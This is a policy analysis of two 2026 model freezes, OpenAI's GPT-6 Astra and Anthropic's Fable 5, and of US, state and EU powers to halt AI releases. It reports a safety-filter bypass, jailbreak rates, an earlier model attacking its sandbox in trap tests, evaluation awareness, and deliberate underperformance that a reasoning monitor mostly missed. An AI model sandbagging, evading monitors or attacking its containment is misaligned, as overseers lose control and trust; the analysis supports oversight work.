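OpenAI compared Astra with its previous best cyber model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and turned off the safeguards it uses in its products.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| The same kind of task, with 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | 5.5% | 39% |
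| ExploitGym: turn 869 known flaws in various software into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench: work out how 262 programs function without seeing their source code, in one attempt | 55.9% | 88% |
| Sandbox Bench: break into software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

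The perfect score is weak evidence, because Astra may have learned about the old flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built the second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Both models did much worse on it, but Astra's lead was larger. Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks.

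The first three tests start from known flaws, and SRE-Bench measures only how well a model can analyse a program. Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber require the model to find the flaws itself. The Critical level covers attacking hardened systems in new ways without human guidance. OpenAI's experts tested this more directly by giving Astra a goal, the target's source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised but could not suggest ideas.

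Astra took 29 hours to build an attack that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the core of an operating system and use one to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

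The security company Irregular, which ran FrontierCyber, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI published these limits but still applied the Critical label. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a critical review of the release, agrees with the rating and notes that Irregular's findings apply only to the budgets and conditions it tested. Astra's later success on AISI's hardest network also supports the rating.

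### What OpenAI relied on to release it

Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was dangerous, it needed a control argument showing that its safeguards would stop people from misusing the model. The argument also had to show that Astra would not launch attacks on its own, or that OpenAI would catch it quickly if it did.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the public version to refuse advanced attack work. In one test, this version completed 2.4 percent of requests for a working demonstration of a software flaw, compared with 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the more advanced functions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate defensive work.

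Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because the attempts were designed to defeat earlier models. Refusals alone are not enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore adds filters that monitor the model's internal activity and its answers, and can block an answer before the user sees it.

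Four outside companies tried to defeat the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. OpenAI's own automated search found new techniques that made Astra help develop attacks, and the company added protections against those techniques. One part of that search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the time spent running the model being attacked.

The evidence about Astra's own behaviour is more disputed. OpenAI added a trap to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI counts this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. Mowshowitz worries that a more capable model may recognise when it would be caught, and would have found a fall of 50 to 75 percent more reassuring than one to zero.

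OpenAI's own results give that objection some support. In simulations of ordinary coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8 percent of cases, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that reliably respected its limits would also avoid the trap every time, so the test cannot show whether Astra avoided it for that reason or because it recognized the test.

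OpenAI's monitors would matter more if Astra were hiding something, but the *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers told both models to answer questions wrongly on purpose and to hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably tell if Astra secretly underperformed.

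Astra did this because testers told it to, and OpenAI has not seen it hide complex reasoning successfully. When it secretly worked on difficult maths problems during a coding task, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. AISI also examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring, but did not have time to finish testing the model working as an agent. Under a strict version of denial by default, OpenAI would have had good reason to wait for those results, since its safety argument relied partly on monitoring agents.

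### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set out what it would do about a Critical model:

- It would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.
- It would add safeguards during the development of any model that had reached the Critical level or that it forecast would do so, even without plans to release it.
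- It expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

OpenAI did not make the planned update in time. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had written only that it "expected" to make the update, so it broke no firm promise. Still, the framework describes security controls in detail for High models but not for Critical ones, so outsiders had no published Critical standard against which to check the company's response when Astra's results arrived.

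During development, OpenAI encrypted copies of Astra, monitored them whenever they used tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. Employees had only restricted access at first.

Whether OpenAI met its duty to halt development depends on when that duty began. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI did not meet the duty taken literally, because some training and testing of Astra continued and the company was still defining stronger security requirements over the following weeks. OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced that day already amounted to a Critical standard, but it did not publish enough detail for anyone to check.

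If the duty began on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the rating, the company has a much better defence, because by then it had specified its safeguards and judged them sufficient. This reading fits the wording, since the duty applies to models that meet the threshold, and in early August OpenAI only suspected that Astra did. But it also lets a company keep developing a model that is already dangerous while deciding how to rate it.

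OpenAI therefore served the main purpose of its rule and arguably complied with its wording, but only because the rule left it room to choose. OpenAI could make the rule clearer by requiring a halt when it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, specifying which kinds of training must stop, and publishing the Critical standard in advance. OpenAI's leaders made the final decision to release Astra. Mowshowitz reports that Brockman said the government had tested the model and asked for no changes.

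### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch.

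Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets past the filters may reach only material inside the margin, such as routine help finding software flaws, and not the dangerous abilities beyond it.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models on its cloud, found a way past the filters. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that followed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person.

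The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

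Anthropic may have had some warning. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, relays a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, officials tried a milder step than a formal order, though it would still have taken Fable off the market.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. Bove puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic still had to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

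### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the bypass added almost no marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose. Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to make Fable find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Weaker models found the same flaws when Anthropic repeated the work. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

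If those tests were sound, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, and its first account was incomplete. On 12 June it said the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. The later disclosure does not refute Anthropic's argument, but it shows why a developer's first account of an incident is a poor basis for a decision.

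Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the filter stops a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new filter also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This would weaken the case for the order, because the same department issued it while the old safeguards were in place. However, Anthropic is the only public source for CAISI's view.

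The government explained its decision only in general terms. Officials feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards, and RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House was particularly concerned about China gaining access. RANE describes a bypass that gave access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic maintains that the technique worked on Fable 5 and exposed none of the underlying model's special cyber abilities. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but he did not say what test the model had failed or passed.

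Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. They had perhaps a day to consider a way around the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking ability, and could not have known whether the same method would work on more dangerous tasks. OpenAI made a similar "cannot rule out" argument about Astra. This argument could justify a short precautionary freeze while experts repeated the test, but it does not explain why the freeze on Fable lasted 18 days, unless the repeated tests found something that neither side has published.

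Anthropic also objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, since every model has some narrow jailbreak. Events in September support this objection. Before Astra launched, OpenAI's testers had found ways to make it help develop attacks. OpenAI said it had dealt with them, but nobody could promise there were no others. The government still asked for no changes. Officials may have had good reasons to treat the models differently, but they have published no standard that would explain the difference.

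Rasser's broader criticism is that the government had no trusted, standard process for checking a claim like Amazon's, and no proportionate response between doing nothing and shutting a model down. In effect, it took one company's word over another's. The government was also already in conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Rasser notes that some would call the June order retaliation, but argues that the process was inadequate even if the government's technical concerns were correct.

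After the order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a technique on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high for ease of use, because Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. With such scores, officials could have ordered a repair within a few days and reserved complete withdrawal for a technique that exposed many dangerous abilities.

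### The two freezes compared

| | Astra | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer could not rule out that its model had crossed a published capability threshold | Another company reported a way past the safeguards |
| Published evidence | Benchmark scores, expert tests and outside evaluators' findings | Anthropic's description of the report and its own repeat tests |
| Authority | OpenAI | US Commerce Department |
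| Scope | Internal work that did not meet new security requirements, and some large training runs | Every foreign national, which in practice meant every user |
| Notice | Public announcement the day after OpenAI's conclusion | Immediate effect on a Friday evening |
| Exit | OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient | The government lifted the order, without published conditions |
| Length | 21 days from the warning to the restart of the largest run, 27 to the first release | 14 days for selected US users of Mythos 5, 19 for users of Fable 5 |
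| Known cost | Delayed research and about 20 percent more computing for monitored work | Lost access for customers, then more false alarms |

The two freezes responded to different failures. OpenAI could no longer argue that its model lacked a dangerous ability. Anthropic had already accepted that its underlying model was dangerous and relied on safeguards to make Fable 5 safe enough for public release, so Amazon's report challenged its argument that those safeguards controlled the risk. A freeze limited to deployments that relied on the bypassed filters would have covered only public access to Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions to bypass, and Anthropic protected it mainly by choosing which partners could use it.

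The government's order restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a foreign hospital's security team lost access. The order also covered foreign staff at Anthropic, some of whom might have helped repair the filters. Restricting foreign users makes more sense if the main fear was China, but a capable state could probably get access through someone with an American account.

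OpenAI's freeze was far easier to carry out, because Astra had no customers who would lose service and no contracts guaranteeing access. Anthropic had to withdraw a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Neither company published a total cost. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, excluding the delay to its research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points to the added risk that the government could switch the company's models off again at any time.

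OpenAI handled the start of its freeze better. It named the threshold, described the evidence and explained what would stop, so other developers could learn how to treat a similar result. The June order shows them only that the government may withdraw a model after a jailbreak.

The June order ended better than OpenAI's freeze did. OpenAI decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough, although the government and outside groups had tested the model. Anthropic needed the government's permission to return, and CAISI, which had not built the new filter, also tested it. That is closer to the independent review a freeze should have, but its value is limited when nobody publishes the conditions for passing.

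### What neither freeze tested

Both models were released or back in use within four weeks. The companies had fixes that someone would accept, so neither case shows what happens when a model stays dangerous and no safeguard is good enough. In that situation, a company would lose the most from denial by default and have the strongest reason to reinterpret its rules.

Neither case shows that a freeze prevented a catastrophe. Anthropic knew of no harm from the reported bypass, and nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had continued all its work on Astra. The absence of a disaster afterwards also does not show that the safeguards worked.

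No independent body with standing power to order a freeze took part in either decision. OpenAI applied its own threshold, which bound no other company, and the Commerce Department used its general export powers. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing and said that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

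The Astra case also leaves open whether a short pause is effective when development moves this fast. Mowshowitz points to OpenAI's disclosure that it had been training a still stronger model since 28 August, the day the large run restarted. On about the fourth day of that training, OpenAI began using some 10,000 agents running the new model to work on a famous mathematical problem. Mowshowitz argues that nobody could have known by then whether the model was aligned, and that if OpenAI can produce a successor this quickly, its pauses will mean little. OpenAI may have tested the new model before giving it that work, but its published safety case was for Astra, which had not yet been released.

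## Legal powers to block or halt a model

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a power Congress created to control exports. Other laws let officials fine a developer or remove its model from a market. These laws differ in what officials must find before acting and in how a company can appeal.

| Power | Who acts | Required finding | Timing | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing under US Executive Order 14409 | Federal government | Unpublished | Up to 30 days before release | Unpublished | None known |
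| US export licence requirement | Commerce Department | A national security or foreign policy concern | Before or after release | Until the department lifts it | To the department, with a narrow role for courts |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | The developer broke the law or its own safety framework | After the violation | Fine only, no halt | The developer can defend itself in court |
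| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | The developer broke the act's duties | After the violation | Fine only, no halt | The developer can defend itself in court |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Mainly after release | No fixed limit | A hearing, then the EU courts |

### The unpublished federal framework

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. In the same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These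 events could give other developers good reason to treat government requests as mandatory.

The administration has not published the framework, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

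If officials expect developers to wait until the government is satisfied, the framework amounts to denial by default. But a developer can't prepare a good safety case for an unknown standard, and outsiders can't check whether two companies faced the same test. Thirty days is also too short to gather some of the best evidence, such as results from an eight-week laboratory trial.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors may find a reason to stop a model, but hiring them does not give anyone the authority to do so.

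### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of certain goods, software and technology. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first writing a general rule, so it could act against Anthropic in a day.

Under the department's regulations, a company exports an item when it sends the item out of the country. It also makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. An engineer on a work visa may therefore need a licence to see certain designs at a Californian company.

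Export controls fit hosted models badly because foreign customers receive only the model's answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In opinions going back to 2009, the department had advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity to foreign customers is not in itself an export. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it concerned the weights rather than remote use of the models, and the department announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access to items such as advanced chips, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover remote use.

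The government's best reply is that a model's answer can contain controlled technology. If a model gives a foreign customer working code for a sophisticated attack, the developer may have transferred that technology just as if an employee had emailed it. This could justify requiring a licence for certain answers or functions, but not easily for every use, because a customer who asks for help with a cover letter receives nothing that export law controls. Export rules also restrict Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence even when no item changes hands, but those restrictions depend on who the user is and what they are doing.

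The order had a firmer legal basis as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, because some of them could presumably inspect the model's code or weights. But the test in export law is whether a foreign person receives something sensitive, which is separate from whether a model is safe to use.

A company has few ways to challenge such an order. It can appeal to a senior official in the same department. Congress exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to ask a court to overturn an agency's arbitrary decision. Anthropic could still have argued that the department had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but the government lifted the order after 18 days, so the company had little time or reason to sue. On the published facts, the order looks legally weak as applied to ordinary users. A court might still have upheld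 it, because judges usually defer to the executive on national security.

### California and New York dropped their bans

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

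Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

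No official can use SB 53 to refuse or halt a release. The attorney general can ask a court to fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. A company that promises denial by default in its framework therefore has a legal duty to keep that promise. But it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

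The $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of a delay. If a delay costs a developer $10 million a day, as in the earlier example, the fine equals the cost of 2.4 hours. A company deciding whether to break its framework would probably worry more about its reputation or later lawsuits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

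The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

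New York's attorney general also has a general power to ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. A developer that kept ignoring the RAISE Act might face such an order, but the court would be acting on the developer's breach of its duties and would not have to decide whether its model was too dangerous. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

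### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's power to halt a model was written specifically for AI. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began, so the Commission could not have used it when the United States acted against Fable 5 in June. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the act.

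A typical case would develop in stages:

1. A panel of independent scientists alerts the Commission's AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU.
2. The Commission demands documents. If they are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code.
3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer safeguards. The Commission can make those promises binding.
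4. If that fails, the Commission requests a restriction, withdrawal or recall.

The Commission must have a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before it can request new safeguards based on an evaluation. Article 93 requires only that a withdrawal be necessary and appropriate, although general EU law also requires it to be proportionate. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases. It can then challenge the measure in the EU's General Court. The measure stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

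Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to the cost of 150 days of delay at $10 million a day. Even if the company put its chance of paying the maximum at one in ten, the expected fine would equal the cost of 15 days of delay.

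The Commission can use this power to freeze a model, but providers don't need permission to release one. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the act's computing threshold, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The power covers only the EU market, so the Commission has no clear way to stop a company from training a model or using it internally in California. A recall also cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

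A company that signs the code of practice must also judge a model's systemic risks acceptable before release and give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it reaches the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and includes the results of any outside evaluations the code requires. The company may submit the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim one. The AI Office does not approve the report, so the company still decides whether the risks are acceptable.

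The EU and the American states have similar rules before a model's release but very different powers after it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around developing and publishing safety frameworks. That consensus covers what companies must document, and only the EU also has the power to withdraw a model.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills that would go further, but none has become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

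| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Denial by default | Freeze power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Put forward by Rep. Lori Trahan | No; it sets no binding federal safety standards | A power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Yes; a developer needs approval before release | A power to block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft released on 2 December | Mostly; models must meet government standards before internal or external use | Yes, through emergency orders |
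| Amodei's outline | Essay published on 30 November | Partly; tests are mandatory, but the government must find an unacceptable risk | Yes, including for training |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of denial by default, in which a model stays unreleased unless someone approves it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would test the models, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

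The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argues that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before a model is widely used, which places the burden of proof on the developer. Jacobs describes the freeze power as a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

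The bill would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe these powers could allow officials to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, that length would grow about 23-fold in that time (2^4.5). The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, so for more than a year the government would have the power to freeze a model without the standards and testing needed to use that power well.

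The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version on 23 July. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put heavier duties on developers that had spent more on AI over the previous three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

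The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought this clause made it worse than no law. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could still adopt the kind of ban that California and New York dropped.

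A narrower House bill from July deals only with emergencies. It would require companies to build a way to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it in certain situations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would not require models to pass a check before release.

Any bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to make AI a priority, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes one public affairs professor who expects a veto and another who thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

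### Amodei's plan and the waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and limits on the pace of the whole industry. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Under the plan, a company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could then block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Stanton quotes Amodei's condition that these decisions follow a "well-defined administrative process", to avoid arbitrary and secretive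 judgments. The June order against Amodei's company did not follow such a process.

The plan's biggest addition to existing law is the power it gives officials over training. A check at public release would have come too late for the risks that Astra posed during testing. But officials would have to decide whether to allow training before the model existed, so they would have to rely on forecasts, tests of earlier models and the company's security. They could easily block a harmless run or allow a dangerous one. Tests of partly trained models would help if the law let officials stop a run after it began.

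Amodei also proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Suppose a company builds a major model every 120 days, using the previous model to help. If development stopped during the wait, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 50 percent and a 90-day wait by 75 percent. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

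Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day version, which would lengthen the same cycle by at most 12 percent. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

A waiting period is easier to check than a judgment about risk because it is a fixed number of days. Officials would still have to define what counts as a much more capable model and which work helps to build its successor. For example, an employee might use the new model to repair ordinary software that the research team also uses. If officials allowed this, an embedded evaluator could notice if employees abused the exception, but an outside regulator probably could not.

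### A reviewer with more than one remedy

A statutory reviewer would be an agency that Congress authorises to judge safety cases, block releases and order freezes. ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate in September for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations, which would provide at least part of this. The main argument for a reviewer is that a developer has a conflict of interest when it judges its own safety case.

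The reviewer should have remedies that suit different problems. A reviewer who can only approve or ban a model may wait too long to act on a moderate danger, or ban a useful model over a fault its developer could fix in days. A statute could set out a scale of remedies like the one below, in which the periods are illustrative.

| Remedy | What the reviewer must find | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order for tests or documents | Reasonable doubt about a threshold or safeguard | 14 days to comply |
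| Repair order | A safeguard failed, but the failure exposes little dangerous ability | 7 days to repair it while the model stays in use |
| Restriction of one deployment class | The safety case for that class no longer holds | 30 days, renewable after a hearing |
| Emergency freeze | Serious and immediate danger | 72 hours, unless a court extends it |
| Refusal of a release | The developer has not shown that the risk is acceptable | Until it presents an adequate case |

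Under this scale, officials could have issued a repair order for Fable 5 in June or, if they feared something worse, frozen public access for 72 hours. To extend the freeze, they would have needed to give a court a reason.

The developer would carry the burden of proof for a new release, and the government reviewer would carry it for an extended freeze. This departs from strict denial by default, because a model already in use could return if the reviewer failed to justify keeping it frozen. That is reasonable when customers rely on the model and its original safety case was sound. If new evidence has refuted the safety case, the burden should shift back to the developer.

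### Capture and political abuse

Large AI companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Big companies can afford lawyers and evaluators that a new competitor cannot, so a costly approval process may protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Limiting the rules to very large training runs and the biggest spenders reduces this problem but misses small models with dangerous abilities.

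Companies can also capture a regulator by making it weak. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks later, Amodei called for a power to block training as well as releases. Lawmakers should therefore judge each bill by its text, whatever its corporate supporters say about safety.

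Private assessors may also be too lenient if developers choose and pay them. An agency could avoid this by assigning the assessors and paying them from a levy on developers, or by running the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch.

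The danger of political abuse is harder to remove. A president could use the power to punish a company that had refused a military contract, or to spare one whose executives were political allies. All three bills place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, and the president can dismiss its head at will. Published thresholds and written reasons would help a court recognise unequal treatment. A law could also require a technical panel with fixed terms to approve any restriction lasting more than 72 hours.

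Supporters of a reviewer can point out that the government already stops models, with no published standard and little judicial review. A statute with firm limits would be safer, but only if officials had to use it. They could avoid the new procedure by using export controls unless Congress also bars the department from using those controls to shut down hosted models for safety reasons.

### Free speech and the burden of proof

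American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone may speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state requiring a censor's approval for films must place the burden of proof on the censor, restrain the film only briefly and ensure a prompt court decision. If judges treated releasing a model like showing a film, denial by default would be very difficult to defend, because it places the burden of proof on the developer.

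A model also performs functions, which the government can regulate more freely than speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in restricting it. A gate based on whether a model can break into a power plant concerns the model's function, so the government would have a good chance of defending it, especially for a hosted service.

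The speech argument is strongest for a researcher who publishes model weights, because publication is a more familiar form of expression than running a commercial service. But nobody can reverse the release of weights. A law could deal with this conflict by requiring a reviewer that wants to stop publication to go to court quickly and prove its case there.

A persuasion threshold would be much harder to defend than one on cyberattacks or weapons. A reviewer who blocked a model for being too persuasive would be restricting it because of how its words affect people. Officials could also use that power against a model whose political answers they disliked. Amodei's list of testing areas does not mention persuasion, and Congress would be wise to leave persuasion out of any power to block releases.

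### Delay and secrecy

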